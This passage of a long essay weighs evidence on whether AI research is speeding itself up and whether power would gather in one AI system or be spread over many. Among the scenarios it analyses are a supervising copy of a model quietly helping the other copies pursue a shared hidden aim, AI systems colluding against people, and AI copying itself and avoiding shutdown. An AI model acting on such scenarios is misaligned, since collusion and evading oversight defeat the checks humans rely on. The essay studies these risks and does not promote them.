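METR also says it may be overestimating the acceleration, because AECI covers tasks that are easy to verify or because Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 was unusually slow. It adds that it may be underestimating the acceleration if automation is still spreading through Anthropic. METR saw no bottleneck that would stop progress in the next 12 months, but it is not confident about this, and its view of the bottlenecks changed several times during the project.

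### How much faster researchers work

If AI is causing the acceleration, it should also be making individual researchers more productive. In informal Slack polls, Anthropic employees who used the company's best internal model estimated on average that it made them about 12 times as productive. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR treated these polls as very weak evidence because employees answered with little thought and because speeding up individuals does not speed up the whole company by the same factor.

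Code is easier to count than productivity. In Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, the company reports that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic adds that this is "almost certainly an overstatement" of the real gain, since it measures quantity and ignores quality. In a July 2026 note, METR worked out what the figure would imply if the new code were as good as the old. Suppose that researchers used to spend half their time coding. Under a standard economic formula, multiplying code by 8 would then multiply their total output by

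8^0.5 ≈ 2.8.

The pace of research would rise by less. If λ in the growth model is 0.5, research would go 2.8^0.5, or about 1.7, times as fast. This matches the effect implied by METR's estimate for Anthropic. The match isn't strong confirmation, because both exponents are guesses, but it shows how reports of eight times as much code and a pace that has less than doubled could both be accurate.

Controlled trials have found smaller effects. In early 2025, METR asked experienced open-source developers to do some tasks with AI and some without, and AI made the tasks take 19% longer. In a later trial, which METR described in February 2026, AI saved developers from the original group about 18% of their time, though the plausible range ran from a 38% saving to a 9% slowdown. New recruits saved 4%, with a range that also included a slowdown. METR thinks the true speed-up could be much higher, because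 the developers and tasks that would benefit the most were often missing from the experiment. These trials also tested older tools on ordinary software projects, so they are weak evidence about Anthropic's internal models in October.

The trials do show that people are bad at judging how much AI speeds them up. In the early 2025 trial, developers believed AI had saved them time when it had slowed them down. Respondents to a survey METR published in May 2026 thought AI had tripled their speed and made their work between 1.4 and 2 times as valuable. Even if those answers are accurate, they imply that much of the extra speed goes into work that matters less.

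### How much of the work AI can lead

A self-sustaining loop would need AI to do more than help with research. In September 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude "led" 26% of its AI research work in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic used its own models to rate the work, so the figure depends on how well Claude can judge who led a project. Naam notes that AI collaborated on or led more than 90% of the tasks in Anthropic's data but completed none autonomously.

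Naam finds a larger gap at OpenAI, which published how often its models completed real research tasks without human help. They succeeded on 86% of tasks that would take a person less than 15 minutes. Their 80% horizon was about 15 minutes over the first seven months of 2026, and the July results were much the same. He would have expected about four hours for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol based on its benchmark scores, 16 times as long.

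The comparison isn't exact, as Naam says. METR's tasks are self-contained and come with complete instructions, while a researcher's request may depend on last week's discussion or on code that only two people understand. OpenAI's researchers could also step in whenever it was convenient, even if the model would eventually have succeeded alone. So 15 minutes may understate what the models can do. But the lack of a clear improvement by July is harder to explain this way, because models improved a great deal on benchmarks over the same period.

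Evidence about cost supports the same conclusion. The Decoder describes a METR test based on a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible, in which people spent about $2,500 for each 1% improvement in speed. METR designed the test after noticing in earlier ones that agents beat people on simple, cheap tasks but fell behind as the tasks got harder and the budgets grew. Agents like that could do much useful work at an AI company while people still did its most difficult research.

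### Is AI research like mathematics?

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expects AI to overcome this weakness soon. In an argument the economist Noah Smith quotes on his blog, Noahpinion, Patel says AI went from worse than most people to better than the best within a few years in fields where people can check answers and let AI practise thousands of times. He thinks AI research has the same features, since a change to a training method either produces a better model or doesn't. He also says much progress comes from persistence and from connecting ideas in neighbouring fields, which current AI does well.

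He adds that AI already works about ten times as fast as a person and never has to stop. A full-time researcher works about 40 of the 168 hours in a week, so one automated researcher could do about 42 times as much work. Patel rounds this up to 50.

Recent mathematics supports his first premise. In late November 2026, Zvi reported in *AI #196* that Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpöge had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers. The proof was written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, and Anthropic used Claude to shorten it from 17.4 million lines to 76,000. A system that can do this is capable of long and difficult reasoning when a computer can check each step.

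But checking an idea about AI can take far more time and computing than checking a proof. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham, 2026) separates the parts of AI development by how easily an agent can improve them. Agents can test a new prompt, or new software around a model, many times a day. Pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text, is probably much harder for them to improve because it needs large, slow experiments. Patel's factor of 50 would apply to the thinking but not to the wait for results.

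Naam and Patel disagree less than they seem to. Naam also expects superhuman AI in fields where a machine can check the answers, including parts of computer science. They differ on how much of AI research can be checked this way. If small experiments turn out to predict large ones well, most of it can, and Patel's analogy is a good one. Otherwise, AI will become extremely good at finding improvements that small experiments can test, but will have to wait for results on those that need large ones.

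### How strong the loop would have to be

In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham and colleagues avoid asking whether self-improvement has "begun", because people use the term for anything from a little help with coding to full autonomy. They ask how strong the feedback is. A simple version of the idea is to suppose that one unit of progress speeds up research enough to bring *s* further units. Those bring *s*² more, and so on, so the total is

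1 + s + s² + s³ + … = 1 / (1 − s).

If *s* is below 1, the sum is finite, so feedback makes progress faster by a fixed factor and the acceleration then stops. If *s* reaches 1, the sum has no limit and the loop sustains itself.

| Strength of the loop, *s* | Eventual pace compared with no feedback |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1 times |
| 0.2 | 1.25 times |
| 0.4 | 1.7 times |
| 0.5 | 2 times |
| 0.6 | 2.5 times |
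| 0.9 | 10 times |
| 1 or more | Keeps accelerating |

A doubling of pace therefore does not prove an intelligence explosion, since a loop with half the strength needed for an explosion would eventually double the pace too. The table shows why small errors in *s* matter more near the threshold. Raising *s* from 0.1 to 0.2 hardly changes the eventual pace, while raising it from 0.8 to 0.9 doubles it.

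Naam estimates that the loop would have to be roughly 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself, which puts *s* between 0.1 and 0.2. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that research productivity rises 9% per index point, and a self-sustaining loop would need 15%, so *s* is about 0.6. METR's figures for Anthropic imply that AI has multiplied the pace by about 1.7, so *s* would be at least 0.4. It could be higher, because a loop takes time to have its full effect and Anthropic's acceleration began only about a year ago.

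These estimates can't all be right. If Naam's is right, AI should speed up progress by no more than about a quarter, which is far less than METR's central estimate. But that would fit the bottom of METR's range, because if Anthropic's pace has risen only 1.3 times and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, AI has multiplied the pace by about 1.2. Naam wrote in September, before METR published its figures, and he acknowledged that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI and that he might be doing the same.

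The exact numbers deserve little weight. Two METR researchers who worked on the Cunningham paper call its estimates "very loose" in a July 2026 note for METR. They are least certain about how model improvements affect the pace of algorithmic progress. The paper covers many ways an acceleration could fizzle out, including shortages of data or of compute for experiments, but the two researchers don't find the evidence for any of them overwhelming and can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration. The strength of the loop may also change as AI takes over more of the work and the easier ideas run out.

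### What progress costs

According to Noahpinion, the economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas accept that AI progress has accelerated but find that each unit of progress has required more spending than the last. They also fit an economic model to the record and conclude that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find, which makes an explosion less likely.

Their finding is compatible with METR's, because a company that doubles its pace while tripling its spending is moving faster and paying more for each step. METR concluded that training compute did not cause the acceleration, but each step could still be getting more expensive, because the company may be spending more on experiments, staff and running its AI agents.

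How bad the rising cost looks depends on the unit of progress. If spending triples every year while the index rises by a steady 15 points, the cost of one index point also triples every year, which looks like sharply diminishing returns. But 15 points make the time horizon eight times as long, so the cost per hour of horizon falls by more than half each year. The dispute depends on how much a better model speeds up the next round of research, and neither the index nor the horizon measures that directly.

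Cost affects how long the acceleration can last. If progress needs ever more money from outside, it will slow when investors and customers stop providing it, whereas a self-sustaining loop could continue on a fixed budget. No AI company has held its budget fixed, so there has been no clean test of the loop.

### Why both sides can cite the same evidence

Much of the disagreement comes from looking at different models. Naam saw no acceleration in the public record in September, but METR found acceleration in private data that included three stronger models. Both can be right, since a company's internal progress appears in public only when it releases a model. Anthropic's progress may also have accelerated while the rest of the industry's has not.

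The two sides also measure different tasks. AI might be improving twice as fast at well-specified problems and hardly at all at deciding which problems to work on. OpenAI's 15-minute horizon and Anthropic's rising scores would then both be accurate. OpenAI has since proposed using perplexity, which doesn't depend on the choice of tasks. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better. Zvi reports that in November OpenAI published how its models' perplexity after pre-training had improved over time, and urged other companies to do the same. Tuning a model to improve its perplexity is harder than tuning it for a benchmark, but perplexity doesn't measure how well a model does research.

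What AI has already done also differs from what developers expect it to do. Anthropic's safety policy includes a threshold at which AI doubles the pace of progress. In August, Anthropic's public risk report described the speed-up as "not yet by a factor of 2". The private version was less certain, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR judged it plausible that models from July had already crossed the threshold.

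On 9 November, Anthropic stated in the system card for its new Mythos 5.2 model that the model had probably not met the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that a day later the company told investors it had determined that the threshold was met. The two statements don't contradict each other, because the second was based on the models Anthropic expected to build and on the company's overall rate of progress. But only the first is a measurement, while the second assumes that the recent acceleration will continue, which Naam, Garicano and Imas doubt.

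## Would power gather in one mind or be spread over many?

If AI research speeds itself up, the gains could go to one system that leaves its rivals behind, or to a large population of systems that copy one another's advances. Most growth models don't distinguish between these outcomes, because they include only the total amount of research labour, regardless of who controls it.

### The case that intelligence is social

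In a March 2026 article in *Science*, Evans and colleagues make the fullest case that power would be spread over many minds. They begin by arguing that human intelligence is already a property of groups, so it is unclear what it would mean for one machine to reach or exceed the "human scale".

They describe each earlier jump in intelligence as the appearance of a new social unit, without any upgrade to individual brains. Among primates, intelligence rose with group size. Language let human knowledge build up over generations, and writing, law and bureaucracy stored it in institutions. They give the example of a Sumerian scribe who kept grain accounts without understanding what these did for the economy, and they consider the accounting system more intelligent than he was.

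Language models continue this sequence, because developers train them on the written record of human social life. Evans and colleagues add that the best models reason by holding a kind of internal debate. They conclude that more powerful AI will come from more complex societies of people and AI agents, and that policies meant to prevent a single supreme machine may target something that will never exist.

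The historical premise is strong and agrees with Henrich's work on culture, but the conclusion doesn't follow from it. Evolution could not easily enlarge human brains and nobody could copy them, so cooperation was the main way for people to become more capable. Developers, however, can make a single model larger or train it for longer, and much of the progress since GPT-2 has come from doing so. It is hard to imagine any number of GPT-2 instances working together to write a program that GPT-5 can write alone.

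Groups can also make their members less sensible. *Superintelligence, collective stupidity, and the AI agents of the future* (2026) argues that people who expect collective superintelligence from AI agents ignore the mechanisms of collective stupidity. Whether a society of agents is wiser than its members depends on how the society works, and finding out requires experiments.

### Voices inside one model

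The claim about internal debate is based on an experimental paper that shares two authors with the *Science* article. In *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought*, Kim, Lai and colleagues (2026) gave 8,262 problems in logic, mathematics, science and other subjects to two reasoning models and several ordinary chat models. Another AI then read the models' written reasoning and marked signs of conversation, such as a question followed by an answer.

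The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 was about 35 percentage points more likely to ask and answer its own questions than DeepSeek-V3, a chat model built on the same base, and 21 points more likely to change perspective. Both comparisons adjust for R1's longer reasoning.

The researchers also tested whether features of dialogue improve reasoning or merely accompany hard thinking. In a small model derived from R1, they found a pattern of activity that goes with expressions of surprise in conversation, such as "Oh!". Strengthening this pattern while the model solved 1,024 arithmetic puzzles raised its accuracy from 27.1% to 54.8%, and weakening it lowered accuracy to 23.8%.

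In a further experiment, they rewarded a small model for correct answers in the right format, and it began to question and contradict itself more often, although they didn't reward this. They also trained some small models first on written dialogues and others on monologues that reached the same correct answers. After 150 steps of further training, one model that had started with dialogues solved 40% of the puzzles, compared with about 18% for the same kind of model that had started with monologues.

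These results are good evidence that arguing with itself helps a model reason, but much weaker evidence that the model contains many minds. The AI judge was fairly accurate at counting the speakers in transcripts of human debates, but those debates did have several speakers. A single novelist can write a convincing quarrel between five characters, and the judge would presumably count five speakers there too.

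Kim and colleagues decline to say whether the reasoning is a discussion among simulated people or one mind's simulation of a discussion. The voices belong to a single mind by the test of shared aims, because they all work on the same answer and share everything any of them writes. Evans and colleagues claim more than the experiments show when they write that conversational structure "causally accounts for" the advantage of leading reasoning models. The intervention that doubled accuracy involved only one small model and one kind of puzzle.

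### A patchwork of lesser agents

In *Distributional AGI Safety*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) suggest that general intelligence may first appear in a network of separate agents, none of which has it alone. They call this the "patchwork AGI hypothesis".

A network of AI agents could, for example, divide the work of writing a financial report. One agent takes the assignment and asks a second to find market news and company filings. A third extracts the revenue and profit figures, a fourth runs code to analyse trends, and the first writes the summary. With enough agents and a good way to find the right one for each task, such a network might cover everything a person can do.

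They expect this mainly because the most powerful model costs too much for most jobs, so businesses will buy cheaper ones that are good enough and combine them. The change might come gradually, or suddenly if somebody introduced better software for dividing up tasks. Developers might also miss it, because they test models one at a time and no single model would have crossed a threshold. Tomašev and colleagues therefore suggest watching for groups of models that routinely solve problems none of their members can solve alone.

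The argument depends partly on how uneven models were when the paper was written. The paper noted that most models had time horizons of under three hours on software tasks. A few months later, METR estimated at least 16 hours for Mythos Preview. As single models become better at more things, fewer tasks will need a combination of models. The point about cost is more durable, because routine work such as sorting invoices doesn't need the most capable model.

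A network of different skills can also have a single owner and a single set of aims. The four agents in the example could be four instances of one model with different tools. Tomašev and colleagues count this as an advantage of AI groups over human ones, because copies of one model should have fewer conflicting aims. So if their hypothesis is right, one *model* is less likely to do everything, but one *agent* made of many parts could still hold the power.

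### What numbers can buy

How much a large group of agents can achieve depends first on how hard the problem is for each of them. Suppose that each agent has a probability *p* of solving a problem and that the attempts are independent. The chance that at least one of *n* agents succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)^n.

| Chance per attempt | Attempts | Chance of at least one success |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 100 | 63% |
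| 1 in 100 | 1,000 | More than 99.9% |
| 1 in a million | 10,000 | 1% |
| 1 in a million | 1 million | 63% |

Running many agents therefore makes an occasional success nearly certain, but helps little with a problem far beyond each agent's ability. It also makes improving the model more valuable. If an upgrade raised each agent's chance of success from one in a million to one in ten thousand, the chance that at least one of 10,000 agents succeeds would rise from 1% to 63%.

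The formula overestimates what copies of one model can solve, because their attempts are not independent. The copies have the same weights, so they tend to try the same ideas and overlook the same ones. Suppose a model succeeds in 1% of its attempts on a large set of problems. If it has a 1% chance on every problem, 100 copies will solve about 63% of them. But if it always solves one problem in a hundred and never solves the others, 100 copies will solve no more than one copy would. Giving the copies different instructions or mixing in other models can make the attempts less alike.

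A swarm also needs a way to recognise the right answer. If 10 of its 10,000 proposed solutions are correct, a reviewer who accepts all the correct ones and 1% of the incorrect ones will approve about 110, of which only 10 are right. Mathematics is unusually well suited to swarms because a computer can check a formal proof almost without error. A swarm that proposed 10,000 plans for winning a war would have no such check, and it could try only one of them.

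### Experiments with groups of agents

The formula describes agents that work alone, but agents in a swarm can also communicate and divide up the work. In an October 2026 essay, Naam reviewed experiments on adding more agents. He concludes that more agents greatly increase speed, because they can work on many problems at once, but help much less with problems that are too hard for one agent.

Naam ranks the possible returns to adding agents by steepness. If output grows as the number of agents raised to the power 0.5, doubling output takes four times as many agents. At a power of 0.2 it takes 32 times as many, and at 0.1 it takes 1,024 times as many. With logarithmic returns, each tenfold increase in agents adds the same fixed amount of output. He thinks the clearest evidence on larger teams points to logarithmic or weaker returns.

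Forecasts of an intelligence explosion assume that adding research labour speeds up progress a great deal. According to Naam, a 2026 paper by Alan Chan and colleagues assumes that doubling research labour makes software improve 2.6 times as fast. He contrasts this with figures from OpenAI, which used 124 times as many tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) per researcher but ran only 1.6 times as many experiments. That would mean experiments increased in proportion to token use raised to a power of about 0.1, although a shortage of chips could also have held them back.

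If Naam is right about research in general, λ in the growth model would shrink as the workforce grew. With output proportional to the logarithm of the number of researchers, λ would be about 0.2 for a team of 100 and 0.1 for a team of 10,000. An explosion requires λ to exceed β, so a smaller λ would make one much less likely.

But improving AI is different from solving one very hard problem, because it can involve thousands of separate changes that different teams could work on at once. Naam also extends his curves to a billion agents, far more than anyone has tested, and he would like more data. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* takes a middle position, expecting automated research to produce an explosion eventually but criticising the usual models for assuming that researchers can use any amount of effort at once.

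A small experiment suggests that larger groups can do worse. In *Flag Game*, Pavlova and Tanaka (2026) showed each agent a different fragment of a hidden national flag and let the agents exchange guesses about the country. When instances of GPT-4o talked in pairs, accuracy peaked at 16 agents and fell in larger groups.

In one run, the flag was France's, which is blue, white and red, while Peru's is red and white. A group of four agents didn't have enough evidence between them, a group of 16 agreed on France, and a group of 64 split between France and Peru. Over many runs, larger groups were less likely to agree on a wrong answer but more likely to split.

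The number 16 is specific to this experiment. It used GPT-4o, a model from 2024, and each agent could remember only eight messages, so each member of a large group never saw most of what the group knew. When every agent could see all the current guesses, better instructions for weighing them raised accuracy from 54% to 81%. The best teams mixed two different models, which made different kinds of mistakes. Pavlova and Tanaka warn against drawing conclusions about real swarms from their game.

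### Ten thousand agents and one proof

OpenAI's work on the Navier–Stokes problem is the most impressive result anyone has claimed for a swarm of AI agents. The problem asks whether the equations of fluid flow can break down, with speeds that grow without limit in a finite time. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes how about 10,000 agents found a case in which this happens.

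On 1 September, OpenAI set several groups of agents to work on different versions of Navier–Stokes and other famous problems. Nearly 100 agents solved a related problem, about fluids without friction, in roughly 50 hours. OpenAI's researchers then moved agents from the other problems to Navier–Stokes, showed them the earlier solution and encouraged the groups to try different approaches. The researchers later collected each group's most useful ideas and passed them to the others. The solution to Navier–Stokes came 88 hours after the start.

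The agents sent 2.7 million messages while working on Navier–Stokes. That would be about 270 for each of 10,000 agents, or three an hour. *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan* (2026) reports Zvi's estimate that the text they generated would have cost a customer about $22 million at retail prices.

This is hard to reconcile with the idea that swarms only do easy work faster. But it doesn't show how much the number of agents contributed, because OpenAI has not reported a comparable attempt with 100 agents or with one. The model was also new, and OpenAI describes it as significantly more capable than GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI replaced it during the work with a version that had received more training. People chose the problems, moved the agents and combined their ideas. The European Mathematical Society's *EMS statement on Navier–Stokes announcement* (2026) points out that OpenAI's own paper acknowledges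 the joint work of mathematicians and models.

Mathematicians mostly believe the result, but the written proof is still being checked. GPT-6 Astra spent another 17 hours producing a version in Lean for a computer to check. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, found that the Lean proof doesn't match the written one. For example, an estimate in the written proof requires four extra derivatives of a function, while the closest Lean theorem requires five. They accept that the Lean code shows the theorem is correct, but argue that the written proof needs ordinary peer review because its steps could still be wrong.

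Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, published after a meeting of mathematicians in London on 29 October, describes the mismatch as unlikely to be fatal. OpenAI responded that its models may have found two distinct proofs. The company does not intend to claim the prize. TVP World's *OpenAI claims AI solved a Millennium Prize math problem* explains that a claimant must first publish in an approved outlet and then wait while other mathematicians examine the work.

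### Does one system pull ahead?

A large swarm gives its owner lasting power only if rivals cannot soon build one as good. Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson debated this on the blog Overcoming Bias in late 2008. Yudkowsky thought a small project might find a few crucial insights and build an AI that could improve itself until it was able to overpower the rest of the world. Hanson expected growth to speed up across the whole economy as many groups developed AI and traded or copied the parts.

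Hanson expected the change to be fast. By his rough estimates, the human economy doubled about every 250,000 years among hunter-gatherers, every 1,000 years among farmers, and every 15 years after industrialisation. Another change of similar size would cut the doubling time to between 3 and 12 weeks. But the methods of farming and industry spread, so no single village or factory ended up in charge of the world. Yudkowsky replied that an AI able to rewrite itself would need to trade with outsiders much less, and that its owners could keep its insights secret.

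The growth equation makes their disagreement more precise. Suppose two companies follow it from the same starting point, one is always three months behind, and neither learns anything from the other. With the same values as before, the leader's efficiency divided by the follower's would be as follows.

| Time since the leader started | r = 0.75 | r = 1 | r = 1.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 1.23 | 1.28 | 1.38 |
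| 3 years | 1.16 | 1.28 | 2.4 |
| 3 years 9 months | 1.14 | 1.28 | 16 |

If *r* is below 1, the follower gradually closes the proportional gap, and if it is exactly 1, the ratio never changes. If it is above 1, a lead of three months can become overwhelming, although the time each round of improvement takes would limit the figure of 16. But if the follower can copy the leader's discoveries, the gap may stay small even when *r* is well above 1. Yudkowsky's scenario therefore needs both strong compounding and good secrecy.

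So far the lead in AI has changed hands often. OpenAI was ahead for about a year after it released GPT-4 in March 2023, until rivals caught up in 2024. Google took first place on the Epoch Capabilities Index with Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025, and OpenAI held it again with GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that open models, whose weights anyone can download, lagged the leading models by about a year. In October 2025 it estimated an average lag of about three months, but it used a different method, and that estimate is now a year old.

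The mathematical work of 2026 shows how fast a lead can shrink. Levent Alpöge of Anthropic and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University had solved one version of the problem about frictionless fluids by mid-August, with help from Anthropic's models. OpenAI started its own effort after hearing a rumour related to their work, and solved a different version within days. On 20 November Alpöge and Buckmaster announced that the Navier–Stokes equations can break down even without the outside force that OpenAI's solution had required. Hindustan Times' *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations* reports that nobody outside their team had yet checked the claim. A rumour was enough to redirect a competitor, which is roughly how Hanson expected advances to spread.

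This record supports Hanson's view, but it mostly covers models that companies have released. OpenAI solved Navier–Stokes with a model that outsiders could not use, and METR's evidence of acceleration at Anthropic also depended on unreleased models. A company could gain a large private lead while public rankings still looked close. We also can't tell from the past few years what would happen if *r* rose above 1.

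In *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism*, Millidge (2026) expects many competing systems because returns to intelligence diminish, hardware is hard to scale up, and the gaps between competitors are narrow. The third reason is the best supported at present, but the gaps could widen quickly, for example if one government took over its country's leading AI companies and combined their computers.

### When many copies act as one

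Even if no single instance dominates, a defender of the warnings can answer that a group of copies with shared aims is one agent. Sable, the AI in Yudkowsky and Soares's story, works this way.

Copies of one model have some advantages over a human organisation. *We are headed into an extreme compute overhang* argues that they would collaborate better than people because their weights are identical, so an improvement to one could be shared with all. A commenter objects that this no longer works once the copies have specialised, because developers can't merge a million separately trained versions into one without losing some of their skills.

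Agents can also reach agreement without a leader. *Artificial intelligence agents spontaneously conform to the majority opinion* (Dolan, 2026) describes a study in which agents adopted the most popular option without outside prompting, and follow-up work in which they conformed to wrong answers too. According to Pavlova and Tanaka, agents in the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face exchanged over 70,000 messages and coordinated around a false belief that only a few of them had originally formed.

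Unity that comes from conformity is fragile, though. In *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026) had groups of agents settle on a shared name for something. Groups that used the same model for the same task could reach opposite decisions just because one group was larger. A group could even choose the opposite of what each agent would have chosen alone. A group like this may act together for a while, but it doesn't have the stable purpose that a plan to take over the world would require.

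Whether instances of one AI model act together depends largely on where their aims come from. If their aims come mainly from their instructions, two instances can work against each other. If training has given the model a lasting aim of its own, every instance will have that aim whatever its instructions, and an instance assigned to supervise the others may quietly help them pursue it.

Rival systems from different developers could provide a better check. Evans and colleagues compare this arrangement to the separation of powers in the US Constitution. In their examples, a labour department's AI audits a company's hiring software, and a court's AI examines the risk assessments that another branch of government uses. They think financial regulators with only spreadsheets would have little chance against colluding trading systems. The proposal extends Lee's point about chess players with their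 own software.

Rival AIs can check one another only if they make different mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Elliot Kim and three co-authors compared more than 350 models. On one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. The errors of the larger and more accurate models were highly correlated even when they came from different companies. A model auditing a rival company's model may therefore miss some of its flaws, even if the two models are not colluding.

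The auditor also has to be nearly as capable as the system it audits, and somebody with authority has to act on what it finds. Today's narrow gaps in capability between systems help with the first requirement. Even if both were met, Karnofsky's worry that the systems on every side might work together against people would remain. Nobody has good evidence that they would, but competition between them doesn't rule it out, since companies that compete for customers have often agreed to fix prices.

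## What evidence would tell the two views apart?

An observation can settle a disagreement only if the two sides expect different results and would change their minds on seeing them. In 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute looked for such observations in a study it later published as *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*. It brought together 11 people worried about AI and 11 sceptics, most of whom had excellent records in forecasting tournaments. Together they searched for questions that could be answered by 2030 and whose answers would change their views the most.

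The typical worried participant put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%, and the typical sceptic put it at 0.12%. Weeks of discussion hardly moved either group. One of the best questions they found for narrowing the disagreement was whether independent evaluators would conclude before 2030 that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. Learning the answer would, on average, narrow the 20-point gap by only about one percentage point.

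The groups agreed on more than those numbers suggest. Both thought it about 90% likely that AI would outperform humans at nearly all economically important intellectual work by 2100. The sceptics put the chance that AI would cause extinction, a large fall in population or widespread misery within the next thousand years at 30%, and the worried group put it at 40%. So most of these sceptics did not believe in a low ceiling on AI's abilities. The study was small and long predates the AI systems of 2026. But if no single event is likely to change either side's mind, it makes more sense to test the four claims in the critics' objection separately.

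### How past predictions turned out

Critics who expected AI to stall have mostly been wrong about particular abilities. Alexander lists doubts that Pinker expressed in 2019, 2022 and 2023. In the 2022 debate, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus pointed out that GPT-3 couldn't work out how many trophies were on a table after someone added one to two others. Alexander predicted that larger models would stop making such mistakes, and Pinker guessed that they would not. GPT-4 could do the sum. In 2023 Pinker noted that AI couldn't work out that a person alive in the morning and the evening was also alive in the afternoon, and he doubted that it would improve exponentially.

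Alexander chose these examples to win an argument, and Marcus has also been right about some things. Before GPT-4 came out, he predicted that it would still state falsehoods and make foolish errors, which it did. In 2022 he published a list of five things he expected AI to be unable to do in 2029, including cooking in an unfamiliar kitchen and turning any published mathematical proof into a form that a computer can check. The kitchen prediction still looks fairly safe, but the one about proofs doesn't, because GPT-6 Astra has produced a computer-checked Navier–Stokes proof.

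Some early warnings have held up poorly too. In the 2008 debate between Hanson and Yudkowsky, Yudkowsky thought a small project might leap ahead of everyone else. So far, the leading systems have come from companies that spent billions of dollars over many years, with rivals close behind. This is evidence against a leap by a small project, but not by a large one. Hanson was not right about everything either. He admired Cyc, a project in which people entered common knowledge by hand as logical statements, but systems that learn from raw text have far surpassed it.

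Christiano expected fairly smooth progress and Yudkowsky expected sudden jumps, so in 2021 they set a more precise test by looking for a near-term question on which they would give different odds. They chose whether an AI could win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for secondary-school students, by 2025. Christiano gave it less than 8% and Yudkowsky more than 16%. In July 2025 models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind scored high enough for gold by solving five of the six problems.

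Yudkowsky won, but the result is modest evidence for his view. He had thought the outcome about twice as likely as Christiano had, so someone who trusted the two men equally beforehand should now favour Yudkowsky by about 2 to 1. Christiano had also put the chance of an AI solving the hardest problem on the exam at less than 4%, and neither company's model solved it. Christiano had said in advance that a gold medal would raise his probability of a sudden takeoff from about 30% to about 50%.

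Panels of forecasters have also underestimated AI on tests. In 2021 the researcher Jacob Steinhardt hired professional forecasters, who predicted that the best model would solve about 13% of a set of competition mathematics problems by mid-2022. It solved 50%. In a 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute's best forecasters expected AI to win the olympiad gold medal in 2035, and its AI experts expected it in 2030. AI safety specialists made a similar mistake about the pace of research. Zvi notes that Ryan Greenblatt, one of the best known, had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, while METR found that Anthropic's pace had roughly doubled.

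Forecasters underestimated how quickly AI would gain skills, but they greatly overestimated how much it would help beginners in the laboratory trial, which tested results in the physical world. Their errors support the defenders on how quickly AI gains skills and the critics on how much those skills achieve.

### The changing pace of "AI 2027"

The team behind "AI 2027" has revised its forecasts in both directions. In *Introducing AI 2027*, Alexander praised a 2021 forecast by the project's leader, Daniel Kokotajlo, as almost entirely right. Alexander worked on the scenario, so he isn't a neutral judge, but he lists some misses. AI beat people at the board game Diplomacy three years earlier than Kokotajlo expected, and a predicted rise in AI propaganda never came. In the new scenario, AI passes the human level in mid-2027 and reaches superintelligence by early 2028.

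Eight months later the team published a new model with later dates. *AGIは2031年、ASIは2034年に来る？* (一色, 2026) gives the model's central estimates as May 2031 for AI that writes software almost on its own and July 2034 for superintelligence. HotNews.ro's *Expertul în AI care a făcut o previziune sumbră* (2026) quotes Kokotajlo as saying that things seemed to be going somewhat more slowly than in the scenario. When the team graded its predictions for 2025, it found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the predicted pace.

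METR's report on Anthropic then changed the team's mind again. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi quotes Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters, who calculates that the acceleration due to AI is five months ahead of the scenario if METR is right. Lifland's median date for a "superhuman AI researcher", a system that could take over AI research, moved from about 2030 to 2027. Kokotajlo had put the chance of such an acceleration at only about 4%.

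The team deserves credit for publishing its mistakes and revisions. But its forecast moved by three years largely because of one report, and the public can't see most of that report's evidence, so the forecast is a weak basis for confidence about 2027. How accurate the scenario looks also depends on the measure used. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, Naam points out that the scenario's forecast for July 2026 was AI that completed 11-hour tasks 80% of the time. That is 44 times OpenAI's 15-minute figure for real research tasks, and even allowing for the different tasks, he doesn't think the scenario is on track.

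### What a rising curve cannot show

Some of the most quoted evidence fits both views. When models answer nearly every question on a benchmark, critics of the warnings can conclude that the test was narrow, while defenders can conclude that AI has become too capable for the test to measure. A progress curve that bends upward doesn't settle the question either, because its shape depends on the scale used, as it does with chess ratings.

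Even a perfect scale wouldn't be enough to determine whether capability is heading for a vertical asymptote. Ord shows that this can't be worked out from how growth has responded to capability so far, even if that is known exactly, because it depends on how growth behaves at all the higher levels that nobody has reached.

Growth under two different rules can look similar in the early years. Suppose the efficiency of AI, *A*, and its yearly growth rate both start at 1. Under the first rule, each doubling of *A* multiplies the growth rate by 1.19, which corresponds to *r* = 1.25 in the standard growth model. Under the second, each doubling adds 0.22 to the growth rate.

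| Year | Each doubling multiplies the growth rate by 1.19 | Each doubling adds 0.22 to the growth rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.2 | 3.2 |
| 2 | 16.0 | 16.3 |
| 3 | 256 | 150 |
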